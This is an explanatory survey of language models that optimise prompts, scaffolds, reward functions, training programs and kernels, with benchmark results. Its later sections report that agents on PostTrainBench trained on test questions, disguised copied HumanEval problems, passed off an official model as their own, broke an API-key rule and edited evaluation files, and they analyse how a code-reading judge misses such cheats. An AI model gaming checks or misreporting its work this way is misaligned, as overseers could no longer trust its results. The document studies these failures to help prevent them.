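Nobody can tell how well a prompt or a scaffold will work by reading it, so most methods rely on trial and error. *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design* (2025) describes a cycle that many of them share. "Program" here can mean a prompt as well as code.

1. Software selects some earlier programs and their scores and puts them in a language model's context window.
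2. The model writes a new program.
3. Software runs the program on a set of tasks and calculates a score.
4. The software adds the program and its score to an archive, and the cycle repeats until the budget runs out.

In symbols, round $t$ is

$$f_t \sim \Pi(\cdot \mid \phi(A)), \qquad s_t = \text{eval}(f_t), \qquad A \leftarrow A \cup \{(f_t, s_t)\},$$

where $A$ is the archive, $\phi$ selects what the model sees, $\Pi$ is the model that writes, $f_t$ is the new program and $s_t$ is its score. Many versions also return error messages, so that the model can fix a program that crashed. The writing model's own weights stay the same throughout. It improves its proposals only because its context window holds better examples each time.

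Several of the best-known methods date from 2023 and 2024. Their designs are still useful, but their scores are no longer relevant because the models they used are long out of date.

### Prompts

In *Large Language Models as Optimizers*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced OPRO, a simple version of the cycle. One model reads the 20 best instructions found so far, with their scores, and three sample problems, then writes eight new instructions. A second model uses each instruction to answer maths questions, and the percentage it gets right becomes that instruction's score.

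In the test, Google's PaLM 2-L answered questions from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. It scored 71.8% with the best-known instruction written by people, "Let's think step by step." It scored 80.2% with "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step," which OPRO found at its 107th step.

OPRO gives the writing model little information about why an instruction worked, and an instruction's score is hard to predict from its wording. "Let's solve the problem together" scored 60.5%, but combining it with the step-by-step instruction, as "Let's work together to solve this problem step by step," lowered the score to 49.4%. The method also needs a capable writing model. *Revisiting OPRO* (2024), which tested the method with Llama 2 models and Gemini Pro, reported that small models are limited as optimisers.

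*DSPy* (Khattab, Singhvi and colleagues, 2023) introduced a way to add worked examples to prompts automatically. A developer writes a short program that lists the steps, such as writing a search query and then answering the question, and supplies a metric that checks the result. Software called a compiler runs the program on training questions and keeps the runs that pass. It then puts the intermediate steps from those runs into the prompts as examples. The developer needs to know the right final answers but doesn't have to write out the intermediate steps.

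On 300 GSM8K problems, GPT-3.5 scored 50.0% when it reasoned before answering but had no examples. It scored 78.6% with human-written examples of reasoning and 80.3% with examples from its own successful runs. On a separate test set, the two kinds of example were about equal, at 72.4% and 72.9%.

*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) gives the writing model much more information than a score. It runs a prompt on a few training tasks and collects the reasoning, the tool calls and any feedback from the scoring program, such as a compiler's error message. The model reads all this, works out what went wrong and rewrites the prompt. If the new prompt does better on the same tasks, GEPA tests it on a larger set and adds it to the pool of prompts.

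One system in the study answered questions by searching Wikipedia twice. Its original prompt for the second search only named the inputs and the output. GEPA rewrote the prompt to specify that the second search should find documents the first had missed. It added that if the first search returned the population of a small parish and the question was about the whole region, the next query should name the region.

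GEPA also keeps prompts that lead on at least one task, unless another prompt makes them redundant, and edits those that lead on many tasks more often. Suppose prompt A gets 70% of questions right and prompt B gets 60%, but only B handles questions about dates. A search that always edits the prompt with the best average would abandon B and lose the instructions that work for dates. On four tasks with Qwen3 8B, GEPA's selection method raised the average score by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 for always editing the best prompt.

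The table gives average scores over six tasks. MIPROv2 is an earlier prompt optimiser, and GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning.

| Method | Qwen3 8B | GPT-4.1 Mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompts | 45.2 | 53.0 |
| MIPROv2 | 47.8 | 58.7 |
| GRPO | 48.9 | not tested |
| GEPA | 54.9 | 65.2 |

GEPA made about 3,900 attempts per task on average, while GRPO made 24,000. This is good evidence that rewriting prompts can beat reinforcement learning when attempts are expensive. The evidence is weaker for large training runs since, as Agrawal and colleagues note, some recent projects use hundreds of thousands of attempts. GRPO also scored higher on one of the six tasks, competition mathematics, by 38% to 32%.

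### Tools for a cheaper model

A tool can do part of a task for a model, whereas a better prompt still leaves the model to do the whole task each time. In *Large Language Models as Tool Makers*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write Python functions for the cheaper GPT-3.5 Turbo to use.

One task was to find a meeting time that suited everyone. GPT-4 read three solved examples and wrote a function that finds where people's free times overlap. If the function crashed, GPT-4 read the error message and tried again. It then turned three more solved examples into calls to the function and checked that the answers were right. GPT-3.5 Turbo received the function and these sample calls, so it only had to turn each new question into a call.

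GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy on the scheduling task rose from 18.9% to 100%. On logic puzzles about the order of five objects, it rose only from 66.4% to 79.7%, probably because turning the clues into a function call is difficult. When the prompt contained reasoning that GPT-4 had written in prose instead of a function, GPT-3.5 Turbo solved only 36.8% of the puzzles.

If a GPT-4 call costs $C$ and a GPT-3.5 Turbo call costs $c$, answering $n$ questions costs $nC$ with GPT-4 alone and about $nc + C$ if GPT-4 writes a tool that GPT-3.5 Turbo then uses. GPT-4 cost at least 15 times as much at the time. At 15 times the price, 240 questions would cost $3{,}600c$ without the tool and $255c$ with it. Writing a tool takes more than one call, but even 20 calls would bring the total to only $540c$.

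On three of the six tasks, the weaker model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, failed in all five attempts to make a tool, mainly because its functions were not general enough and might work only on the examples it had seen. The checks after the first draft covered only three examples, and when one failed, GPT-4 could correct the call but not the function. Wolfe's *Can language models make their own tools?* describes CREATOR, a similar method released within days of this one, which can revise the tool after an error.

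### Scaffolds

In *Automated Design of Agentic Systems*, Hu, Lu and Clune (2024) let a model design the whole scaffold. Their method, Meta Agent Search, has GPT-4 write a Python function that receives a task and returns an answer. The function can call a language model any number of times, with any prompts and in any order. The method keeps an archive of designs, starting with ones that people invented, such as asking for several answers and taking a vote. GPT-4 describes a new idea, writes the code and reviews it twice for novelty. If the code fails in testing, GPT-4 has up to five chances to fix it.

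The agents themselves ran on GPT-3.5 to save money. After 30 rounds, the best agent scored 53.4% on maths problems in several languages, compared with 39.0% for the best hand-designed agent and 30.6% for OPRO, which could change only the prompt. The gains on science and general knowledge were three or four points, which could be due to chance. Hu, Lu and Clune suggest that GPT-3.5 didn't know enough to answer those questions, and a scaffold without outside sources can't supply the missing knowledge.

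In Meta Agent Search, GPT-4 improves other agents but never its own scaffold. In *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a coding agent rewrites its own code. It is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical system that changes itself only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tests each new version on coding tasks instead.

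The system starts with a simple agent that runs on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and can execute commands and edit files. In each of 80 rounds, software picks an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. The agent studies records of its own test runs, proposes a new feature and adds it to a copy of its code. The copy joins the archive if it can still edit code, even when it scores lower than its parent. Keeping lower-scoring agents proved useful, since two of the best agent's ancestors had scored lower than their parents.

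The best agent solved 50.0% of a sample of tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which agents try to fix problems in real software, while the original agent solved 20.0%. The new agent could view and edit part of a file instead of the whole, and it could make several attempts at a task and have a model choose the best. Human engineers also use features like these. The new agent did about as well as the best open-source agent that the benchmark's team had checked, but commercial agents did better. One run took about two weeks.

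Zhang and colleagues also ran two simpler versions. In one, the original agent made all the changes, so improvements in coding could not lead to better changes later. In the other, the software kept only the latest working agent. Both improved less than the full system.

The Darwin Gödel Machine is based on the assumption that an agent that gets better at coding also gets better at improving itself, since both involve writing code. This assumption fails for other work, because an agent that gets better at marking essays may be no better at rewriting its own scaffold. *Hyperagents* (2026) therefore extends the method beyond coding and lets an agent edit the code of the improvement procedure itself, including how it proposes and applies later changes.

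Other successors to the Darwin Gödel Machine change the evidence used to make each edit. In the original, an agent learns from its own attempts. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) compares several agents' attempts at the same task, making it easier to identify the feature that caused their results to differ. In Group-Evolving Agents, according to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), two parent agents share their code changes and test records before the next round.

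### Reward functions

A mistake in a reward function is harder to undo than a bad edit to a scaffold, because training carries it into the weights.

*Eureka* (2023) used a language model to write reward functions for simulated robots. The model reads a description of the task and the simulation's code, then writes several reward functions. Software trains a robot's controller with each one and measures the resulting behaviour with a separate fitness function that people supply. The model then receives the best reward function and a report on its results, and uses them to write the next set. The process repeats because the first reward functions may not run or may train the robot poorly.

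A separate reward function is useful because the fitness function alone may give training little guidance. If the fitness function measures how far a robot walks, a robot that can't yet stand scores close to zero whatever it tries. A reward function can give it partial credit for progress toward walking.

This can go wrong. Suppose people want a robot to walk and define fitness as the distance it covers in ten seconds. The model writes a reward function that adds a bonus for each step, to encourage the robot to lift its feet.

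```
def reward(robot):
    return robot.metres_gained + 0.5 * robot.feet_landed
```

The software calls this function many times a second and adds up the results. A robot that walks 10 metres in 15 steps earns 10 + 7.5 = 17.5. A robot that takes 50 steps on the spot earns 25, so training produces a robot that marches on the spot. This is reward hacking, which means raising a measured score without achieving what the score was meant to measure.

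The fitness function reveals the problem because the robot has covered no distance. The report shows that all the reward came from the bonus, so the model removes the bonus.

```
def reward(robot):
    return robot.metres_gained
```

The next robot throws itself forward and rolls for 12 metres. A walking robot would have covered 10, so the search ranks rolling higher. The fault is now in the fitness function, which the model can't change. Someone has to see the robot rolling and change the fitness function to count only distance covered with the torso at least 0.8 metres above the floor. Rolling then scores zero, and the model adds the same condition to the reward.

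```
def reward(robot):
    if robot.torso_height < 0.8:
        return -1
    return robot.metres_gained
```

A robot trained this way is rewarded for staying upright and walking, but it might still slam its feet down hard enough to damage a real machine, since neither program measures how hard its feet land.

### When the score is incomplete

All these methods keep whatever scores well, so they can worsen anything the score doesn't measure. In the GSM8K experiments, the metric used only the last number in an answer. For a program that was supposed to give the answer directly, DSPy's compiler found examples that put reasoning before the answer in the answer field. Khattab and colleagues had not planned this, but it raised accuracy. The same prompt could break a product whose software requires that field to contain only a number.

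A search can also optimize for a bad goal. Agrawal and colleagues reversed GEPA's score so that it rewarded wrong answers, while still requiring the prompt to describe the task correctly. GEPA wrote a prompt that included irrelevant facts about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins. With this prompt, GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on competition mathematics fell from 76% to 10%, mostly because the model ended its responses with the placeholder for the answer instead of the answer.

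Zhang and colleagues warn that an incomplete benchmark could make a self-improving agent worse in ways that build up over generations. Suppose an agent finishes more tasks in the time allowed because it stops making backups before it overwrites files. The benchmark never penalises this, so the agent's descendants inherit the change and may build on it. Zhang and colleagues ran their agents in a sandbox with time limits and kept a record of every change. They found no harmful behaviour, but they scored the agents only on coding.

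Even a complete score can be misleading if it comes from too few tasks. Suppose a search produces 20 agents that would each solve 40% of all possible tasks, and tests each agent on 60 tasks. By luck alone, the best will score about 52% on average. The Darwin Gödel Machine's results on Polyglot, a benchmark in several programming languages, fit this pattern. The best agent scored 38.0% on the 50 tasks that guided the search but 30.7% on the full benchmark, while the original agent scored about 14% on both.

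Developers can correct for luck by testing the winner on tasks that the search never used. But if the same program scores the new tasks, it will miss the same flaws. For example, a robot that scored well by rolling would also score well on a new stretch of floor.

### Whether gains carry over

A program found with one model or task often helps with others, though the benefit varies. The table compares results on models and tasks that the search did not use. The baseline is the best hand-designed agent for Meta Agent Search and the original prompt or agent for the other methods. The range for Meta Agent Search covers the three transferred agents.

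| Method | Where the search took place | Where researchers tried the result | Baseline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA | Qwen3 8B | GPT-4.1 Mini | 53.0 | 62.0 |
| Meta Agent Search | Multilingual maths | GSM8K | 43.6 | 64.5 to 69.5 |
| Meta Agent Search | Multilingual maths | General knowledge | 65.9 | 62.4 to 67.0 |
| Meta Agent Search | Visual puzzles, GPT-3.5 | Visual puzzles, Claude Sonnet | 39.3 | 38.7 to 48.3 |
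| Darwin Gödel Machine | SWE-bench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | SWE-bench, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0 | 59.5 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | SWE-bench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | SWE-bench, o3-mini | 23.0 | 33.0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | SWE-bench | Polyglot | 14.2 | 28.9 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Polyglot | SWE-bench | 20.0 | 24.5 |

GEPA's prompts kept about three quarters of the gain that GEPA achieved when it worked with GPT-4.1 Mini directly. Most of that gain came from a few tasks. Accuracy on the Wikipedia questions rose by 27.7 points, while scores for following instructions and for one of the maths tests rose by only one or two points.

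General improvements seem to transfer best. Almost any coding agent benefits from being able to edit part of a file, which may explain why the scaffold developed on SWE-bench did nearly as well on Polyglot as the one developed there. A scaffold that makes up for one model's weakness is less likely to help another. The best agent for GPT-3.5 on the visual puzzles used an elaborate feedback system, but Claude Sonnet did better with a simpler design. Hu, Lu and Clune think GPT-3.5 needed the extra feedback because it was worse at judging and correcting its own answers.

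None of these tests used a 2026 model. Newer models may already do what older prompts and scaffolds were written to elicit, such as working through a problem in steps. Developers therefore need to retest an optimised program when they change the model, and may need to repeat the search. Repeating the search is fairly easy with DSPy, because the developer can compile the same short program for the new model. Compiling took minutes or tens of minutes in the 2023 experiments, while a run of the Darwin Gödel Machine took two weeks.

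## Writing the code that trains other models

Language models now also write training programs, which change another model's weights. Prompts and scaffolds leave the weights unchanged, so a developer can swap them in minutes. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models write such programs by giving agents a base model, one powerful chip and ten hours to make the model good at a chosen task.

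### The parts of a training program

A much simplified program that fine-tunes a language model on programming exercises might look like this:

```
examples = load("programming_exercises")
examples = [e for e in examples if not in_test(e)]
for batch in split(examples, size=8):
    loss = model.loss(batch)
    loss.backward()
    optimiser.step()
print(evaluate(model, "HumanEval"))
```

The first two lines choose the data, here exercises with good answers, and remove any that also appear in the test. The fourth line computes the objective, a number that training is meant to lower. For fine-tuning, it is usually the loss $L(\theta)$ of a model with weights $\theta$ on the good answers. This is the loss from Toolformer's filter, except that every token of the answer counts equally. If a model gives the three tokens of an answer probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, the loss is 0.11 + 0.22 + 2.30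 = 2.63, and most of it comes from the third token.

The next two lines work out how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, then adjust the weights. The part that adjusts them is the optimiser, and its simplest form is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla L(\theta).$$

The learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of each adjustment. A rate that is too large can ruin the model, and one that is too small makes training take more than ten hours. The last line evaluates the result. The code relies on kernels, small programs that carry out operations such as matrix multiplication on a particular chip.

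Agents write some of these parts and take others from existing software. The table shows how the work was divided in *PostTrainBench*.

| Part | Who supplied it |
|---|---|
| Data | The agent found, filtered or wrote it |
| Objective | The agent chose it, nearly always the fine-tuning loss above |
| Optimiser | Standard libraries, with settings chosen by the agent |
| Evaluation | The researchers, who forbade agents to change it |
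| Kernels | Standard libraries |

Every agent relied mainly on fine-tuning, although all were free to use any method. Only Claude models tried reinforcement learning, always as a second stage after fine-tuning and with a simple reward for a correct final answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 33% of its tasks and Claude Opus 4.6 in 3%. The agents put most of their effort into the data and the settings. Opus 4.6 typically wrote three to eight versions of its training script for a task, sometimes more.

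Agents also chose how many of the weights to train. GPT-5.3 Codex almost always used LoRA, which freezes the original weights, trains two narrow matrices for each large weight matrix, and adds their product to it. A square matrix with 2,560 rows has about 6.6 million weights, while two 2,560 by 16 matrices have 81,920 in total, about 1% as many. Gemini 3.1 Pro trained all the weights in about two thirds of its tasks, which takes more memory.

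### The test

Among older benchmarks, MLE-bench uses 75 machine-learning competitions from the website Kaggle, and RE-Bench, from 2024, compares agents with human experts on open-ended research problems. Neither tests whether an agent can take a language model through post-training from start to finish.

In *PostTrainBench*, each run pairs one of seven tests with one of four base models, which have 1.7 to 4 billion weights. The agent gets an H100 (an Nvidia chip widely used for training), internet access and a program that runs the test, but no training code or data. It must not train on the test questions, change the evaluation program or start from any other model. Nobody answers its questions or gives it advice during the run.

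Rank and colleagues compared the results with the developers' official post-trained versions of the same four models. Each side has an advantage in this comparison. Developers can use thousands of chip-hours to train an official version, but it has to chat, write code, do math and decline harmful requests, whereas the agent needs to improve only one score.

### One recorded run

In one of the published records, Claude Opus 4.5 trains Google's base model Gemma-3-4B for HumanEval, the set of short programming problems on which Codex was first tested.

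1. The agent ran 20 of the problems to get a starting score, which was 0%.
2. It searched the web for programming exercises and wrote a training script that used LoRA. The script discarded any exercise that contained one of more than 70 function names from the test. HumanEval has 164 problems, so this list may have missed some.
3. It started training on 203,178 examples, to be read twice. After 5 hours and 43 minutes, the run was 38% complete and needed another nine hours. The command then hit a time limit and stopped.
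4. With just under four hours left, the agent cut the data to 20,000 examples, read once, and this run finished.
5. The evaluation program crashed because a configuration file was missing. The agent worked out that Gemma 3 also handles images and needs a file for preparing them, and it copied the file from the original model. The score was 28.7% on 150 problems.
6. It trained again, on 30,000 examples read twice, and reached 37.3%.

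The run took 9 hours and 20 minutes, and using Claude cost $4.62. More than half the time went on a training run that needed almost 15 hours, although the budget was only ten. The agent could have discovered this by training for a few minutes and measuring the speed. It recovered from this mistake and from the crash without help. An engineer would recognise both problems.

The agent chose between its attempts by testing them on HumanEval itself. The rules allowed this, but it means the final score is partly due to luck, as when a search over scaffolds keeps the agent that happened to score highest.

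### What the combined score measures

Rank and colleagues combine the seven tests into one score by giving each test a weight proportional to

$$w_i = \frac{1}{s_i^{\text{official}} - s_i^{\text{base}}},$$

where the two scores are those of the official versions and the untrained base models, averaged over the four models. The weights are then scaled to add up to 1. Official training raises function calling by 83.5 points and competition maths by 27.5, so a point in competition maths counts about three times as much. In effect, each test contributes equally. Closing the whole gap between the base models and the official versions on any one test adds about 6.2 points to the combined score.

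The table shows the results from March 2026, when Claude Opus 4.6 was the best agent.

| Test | Weight | Base models | Base models with examples | Trained by Claude Opus 4.6 | Official versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function calling | 0.075 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 75.9 | 85.0 |
| School maths | 0.094 | 20.4 | 45.0 | 41.0 | 87.0 |
| Programming | 0.106 | 12.8 | 31.5 | 24.7 | 71.5 |
| Creative writing | 0.090 | 1.3 | 7.2 | 7.8 | 70.2 |
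| Health advice | 0.184 | 9.5 | 19.1 | 18.8 | 43.3 |
| Graduate science | 0.225 | 8.5 | 22.6 | 25.5 | 36.2 |
| Competition maths | 0.227 | 1.7 | 5.1 | 5.0 | 29.2 |
| Combined | | 7.5 | 18.1 | 23.2 | 51.1 |

The agent tripled the base models' score of 7.5% and closed 36% of the gap to the official versions. But 7.5% is a very low starting point. The base models scored 8.5% on the science questions, where random guessing would give 25%, because they often failed to answer in the required format. The evaluation presents every question in a chat format, which base models have not been trained to follow.

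The fourth column therefore matters more than the third. The researchers got its 18.1% score from the same base models without any training, by dropping the chat layout and putting a few worked examples in the prompt. Much of the apparent effect of training could be achieved by showing the model what an answer looks like.

The remaining lead of about five points comes entirely from function calling. Under the paper's weights, Opus 4.6 gains 5.5 points over the examples on that test and loses about half a point across the other six combined. None of the other agents clearly beat the examples on those six tests either. Training raised the function-calling score, which the examples left almost unchanged.

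### Beating the official versions

GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Gemma-3-4B to score 89% on function calling, while Google's official version scores 67%. An agent also trained Hugging Face's SmolLM3-3B to score 91%, compared with 84% for the official version, which its developers had trained to use tools. These results show that a few hours of training aimed at one measurable skill can beat a general training process on that skill. The researchers note that the results don't show that the agent could have produced Google's model.

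The 89% is also far from typical. GPT-5.1 Codex Max averaged 30.8% on function calling over all its runs, partly because a run that broke the rules received the score of the untrained base model. The test covers only simple, single calls.

Rank and colleagues also report that an agent brought Gemma-3-4B to 33% on the science questions, compared with 31% for the official version. With 448 questions, a two-point difference could easily be chance, though they call it a substantial gain.

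### What makes an agent better at training

Newer models did better. Rank and colleagues point to the rise from 9.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 23.2% for Claude Opus 4.6 within about six months, but this compares a mid-sized model with a large one. Within each class, the rise was about six points, from 17.1% for Opus 4.5 to 23.2% for Opus 4.6, and from 9.9% for Sonnet 4.5 to 16.4% for Sonnet 4.6.

The scaffold could matter just as much. GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored 19.7% in OpenAI's scaffold and 7.7% in the open-source scaffold OpenCode. The lower score is about what the base models scored without further training. Claude Opus 4.5 did equally well in OpenCode and in Anthropic's scaffold.

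Many agents also stopped long before the ten-hour limit, some after two or three hours. The researchers later added entries in which someone told the agent to continue each time it stopped early, according to the changelog on the *PostTrainBench* website.

Scores have risen since March, so the March results understate what the strongest agents can do now. The later conference version of *PostTrainBench* reports a score of 27.9% for the best agent, and by late April Claude Opus 4.7 led the website's ranking.

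Results also remain erratic. *TrainExplorer* (2026) reports *PostTrainBench* scores for a method called Meta-Train, run on GLM-5.2. The method brought SmolLM3-3B to 92% on function calling, above the official version's score. Gemma-3-4B scored 6% on the same task, no better than before training, even though the method raised its school maths score from 6% to 64%.

### Giving the agent a laboratory's habits

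Human engineers reuse scripts that work, make routine checks and keep notes on what failed in earlier training runs. In *AutoTrainess*, Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026) gave agents similar aids and tested them on *PostTrainBench*.

The aids cover four stages of the work. For data, the agent must check how the test presents its questions before choosing a format, then check its examples for duplicates, garbage and leaked test questions. For training, it must use one fixed software package and try a small run before a large one. Trying a small run first would have saved Claude Opus 4.5 several hours. After each evaluation, the agent reads 15 randomly chosen answers and decides whether the main failures come from the data, the training or the format. Finally, it records what it did and sets a measurable aim for the next attempt.

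With these aids, GPT-5.4's score rose from 23.2% to 26.9%, and the score of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a weaker model, rose from 12.1% to 19.6%. The next table breaks down GPT-5.4's results by base model. The second column applies *PostTrainBench*'s weights to the scores that each base model got with examples in its prompt.

| Base model | Examples in the prompt | GPT-5.4 without the aids | GPT-5.4 with the aids | Official version |
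|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 18.4 | 16.9 | 25.7 | 49.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 28.6 | 27.1 | 32.6 | 63.8 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 14.9 | 24.0 | 25.6 | 44.8 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 10.3 | 24.9 | 23.9 | 46.6 |

Without the aids, GPT-5.4 did slightly worse than few-shot prompting on both Qwen models and much better on the other two. With them, it beat few-shot prompting on all four. Few-shot prompting is therefore a strong baseline for only some of the base models. In the recorded HumanEval run, for example, Gemma-3-4B scored 37.3% after training but 0.5% with examples in its prompt.

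The size of the gain from the aids is uncertain. Rank and colleagues measured 20.2% for GPT-5.4 in the same scaffold, three points below the baseline that Yu and colleagues obtained on a different chip, the H20. This difference between two measurements of the unaided agent is almost as large as the gain attributed to the aids. Oddly, removing only the training aids lowered the score on Qwen3-4B from 32.6% to 20.2%, well below the 26.7% for an agent with no aids. The other aids may depend on the training aids, since the agent's evaluation commands failed more often without them, but chance may also have contributed.

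Even with the aids, most attempts failed. In the experiments on Qwen3-4B, the agent trained and evaluated a model 111 times and kept an improvement seven times.

### How agents broke the rules

Rank and colleagues had a second AI system, running on GPT-5.1 Codex, check the code from each run for test data in the training set or the use of a forbidden starting model. If it found a violation, the run received the base model's score.

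In a later batch of agents, the judge flagged 23 runs by five agents for contamination, meaning that test material had got into the training data. Claude Opus 4.6, the highest scorer, had 12 of its 84 runs flagged, including eight on HumanEval. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the runner-up, had none.

Some violations were blatant. MiniMax M2.5 loaded all 448 science questions, repeated them ten times, and wrote in a code comment that this was to overfit to the test. Others took more effort. In one case, Opus 4.6 copied HumanEval problems, with their solutions and test cases, and added "_custom" to the function names. It also checked which function-calling questions its model had got wrong and wrote training examples aimed at those failures. That is closer to normal engineering practice, but the final score came from the same questions.

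Kimi K2.5 broke the rule about models by submitting the official version of Qwen3-1.7B as its own work after several failed attempts to train the model. It explained this in a note inside the script and hid no files, but anyone who looked only at the score would have thought the training had succeeded.

The violation by GPT-5.1 Codex Max is the best documented. Some of the tests use an OpenAI model as the judge, so the evaluation program needed an API key, a password that lets software use a paid service. The agents had written instructions to use the key only for evaluation. About two and a half hours into a run on creative writing, the agent noted that it was not allowed to generate training data with the key and looked for open datasets instead. The models it trained next produced garbled text. Around the seventh hour, it used the key to generate training data with GPT-4o mini, without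 mentioning the rule again. Rank and colleagues think the rule had probably dropped out of its context window by then. If so, the violation was partly a failure of memory, which a scaffold could prevent by repeating the rules. A key that worked only inside the evaluation program would have prevented the violation.

Rank and colleagues suggest that more capable agents are better at finding ways to cheat, and note that the best agent, Opus 4.6, had the most flags. The evidence for a trend is weak, because Opus 4.6 had three times as many runs as agents tested only once. Kimi K2.5 broke rules on four different tests in only 28 runs, which is at least 14% of them, the same rate as Opus 4.6. The second-best agent had no flags. The ingenuity of some of Opus 4.6's violations is better evidence than their number, because a disguised copy is harder for a judge to find.

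The true number of violations could be higher or lower than the number of flags. The judge was instructed to treat unclear cases as violations, which makes false positives more likely. It also worked mainly from the code, where agents had often labelled what they were doing. For example, a comment in one of Opus 4.6's scripts identified two entries as exact copies of test questions. An agent that left out such comments would be harder to catch.

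### Reward hacking in general

Rank and colleagues count all these cases as reward hacking, and the marching robot in the earlier example is another. No rule prohibited the robot from marching on the spot, but the agents had a written rule against training on test data, so many of their violations were disobedience as well as exploitation of a badly designed score.

Some cases of training on test questions may have been mistakes. The function-calling benchmark is stored online with its test questions in a section named "train". GPT-5.1 Codex Max repeatedly trained on that section, in runs with three of the four base models, and often seems not to have identified it as test data. Accidental and deliberate copying have the same effect on the score but need different remedies. Renaming the section would prevent the mistake but would not stop an agent that disguises copied questions.

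Reward hacking usually happens because the score leaves out something people care about, as it did with the robot, or because the system has access to the answers or to the program that computes the score. In early trials of *PostTrainBench*, an agent running in Codex edited the evaluation software to inflate its results. In another run, Gemini 3 Pro trained a model with the wrong chat layout, then changed the model's configuration file so that the evaluation program would misidentify the model's type and use a layout that suited the model. Gemini reported this change in its final message. The researchers later repeated some runs in which agents had edited the layout.

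Task difficulty also seems to contribute to violations. Kimi K2.5's substitution and GPT-5.1 Codex Max's use of the key both came after hours of failed training, although Rank and colleagues argue that Opus 4.6's record is not a case of weak models cutting corners out of desperation. Hard tasks where the legitimate approach keeps failing may be a good place to look for violations.

*To Train or To Game*, an essay on the benchmark, blames its design. The easiest way to improve the score was often illegitimate, and the researchers enforced the rules only afterwards. From the agent's point of view, the essay argues, there was no meaningful difference between improving the model and gaming the test. This goes too far, because the instructions stated the difference and most agents acknowledged it early on. But the essay is right that a penalty after the fact is a weak deterrent. Suppose honest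 training scores $h$, the untrained model scores $b$, cheating scores $c$, and the judge catches a share $d$ of cheats and gives them $b$. Cheating produces the higher average score whenever

$$(1-d)\,c + d\,b > h, \qquad\text{or}\qquad d < \frac{c-h}{c-b}.$$

On the programming test, models that Opus 4.6 trained honestly scored about 25, and untrained models scored 13. If copying the test gave 90 and a caught cheat was given the untrained score, the judge would have to catch more than 65/77, or about 84%, of cheats for honest training to score higher on average. The agents probably didn't calculate this. But if a developer used this score as the reward in reinforcement learning, the algorithm would strengthen whatever behaviour scored best on average.

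Removing the opportunity to cheat is more effective. Evaluators can compute the final score on unpublished questions, run the evaluation on a machine the agent can't reach, and compare the submitted weights with those of known models. None of these steps requires a judge to interpret the agent's code, though they would not help if the score measured the wrong thing.

### Faster code for the chips

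Kernels are easier to score than trained models. A program can run the new kernel and a trusted one on the same inputs, compare the outputs and time both. Kernels therefore suit the cycle of proposing, running and scoring that works for prompts and scaffolds.

The same result can take very different amounts of work. To multiply two square matrices with 4,096 rows each, a naive kernel fetches about 137 billion numbers from the chip's main memory. A kernel that works on blocks of 128 by 128, and keeps each block in fast memory while it is needed, fetches about 1.1 billion. The best way to divide the work depends on the chip and the shape of the matrices, so there are many options to search.

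*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that searches by the same cycle, using an evaluator that the user normally provides. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that AlphaEvolve found a better way to divide a large matrix multiplication used in training Gemini, Google's language model. This made the multiplication kernel 23% faster and shortened training by 1%.

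These two figures imply that the kernel took up only about 5% of the training time. If it takes a share $f$ of the time and runs 1.23 times as fast, the saving is

$$f\left(1 - \frac{1}{1.23}\right) = 0.187 f,$$

which equals 1% when $f$ is about 0.053. Even an infinitely fast version of this kernel would have saved little more than 5%. A 1% saving is still worth having on a training run of that size, but it doesn't mean that AlphaEvolve made Gemini's development 23% faster. Google Cloud adds that a better way of scheduling tasks, also found by AlphaEvolve, recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing capacity. All these figures come from the company.

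Independent benchmarks give a better idea of where such methods work. *KernelShift* (2026) tested coding agents on kernels for Arm processors, which are common in phones and also used in data centres. The best agents' code ran up to 2.74 times as fast as the expert-written versions in one general-purpose library and 1.95 times as fast in another. Code optimised automatically by a compiler reached at most 0.47 times the experts' speed. On six kernels that the hardware vendor had tuned, however, the best agent, Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, averaged only 0.70 times the vendor's speed and was faster on two. Agents seem to gain most on kernels where the expert-written code leaves the most room for improvement.

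On other chips, the evidence comes from the people who built the systems. *MaxKernel* (2026) reports an average speed-up of 1.62 times over Google's standard compiler on *JAXBench* (2026), a benchmark of code for Google's TPU chips. *CAKE* (2026) evolved kernels for Nvidia's B200, a recent GPU, the type of chip most developers use to train models. One of its matrix-multiplication kernels averaged 1.27 times its baseline's speed over four matrix shapes but ran at 0.94 times that speed on one small shape, so a model that mostly used that shape would have become slower despite the good average. A further round of search raised the figure for that shape to 1.02.

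AlphaEvolve has also proposed a change to an arithmetic circuit in Google's TPUs, which Google built into a coming generation of the chips after checking that the new circuit still computed the right results. This check has to be much stricter than for a kernel, which can be replaced the same day if it is faulty, because a circuit can't be edited once the chip has been made. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), an update a year later, describes the system as a regular tool for designing the next TPUs. It also credits AlphaEvolve with finding, in two days, better rules for what a computer should keep in its fast memory, work that had previously taken people months.

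## What a model passes on to the models it trains

Unlike a kernel, a newly trained model has no trusted version to compare it with, so reviewers have to test its behaviour and inspect what went into it. A language model that builds another model can influence it through the training data and objective it writes, the scores it gives as a judge, and any mistakes in its code.

| Route | What a reviewer can see | What can escape notice |
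|---|---|---|
| Training data | Every example, including false or offensive ones | Faint statistical patterns, and effects far beyond the subject of the examples |
| Scores as a judge | Each output and its score, and crude biases such as higher marks for long answers | Slight preferences spread over thousands of scores |
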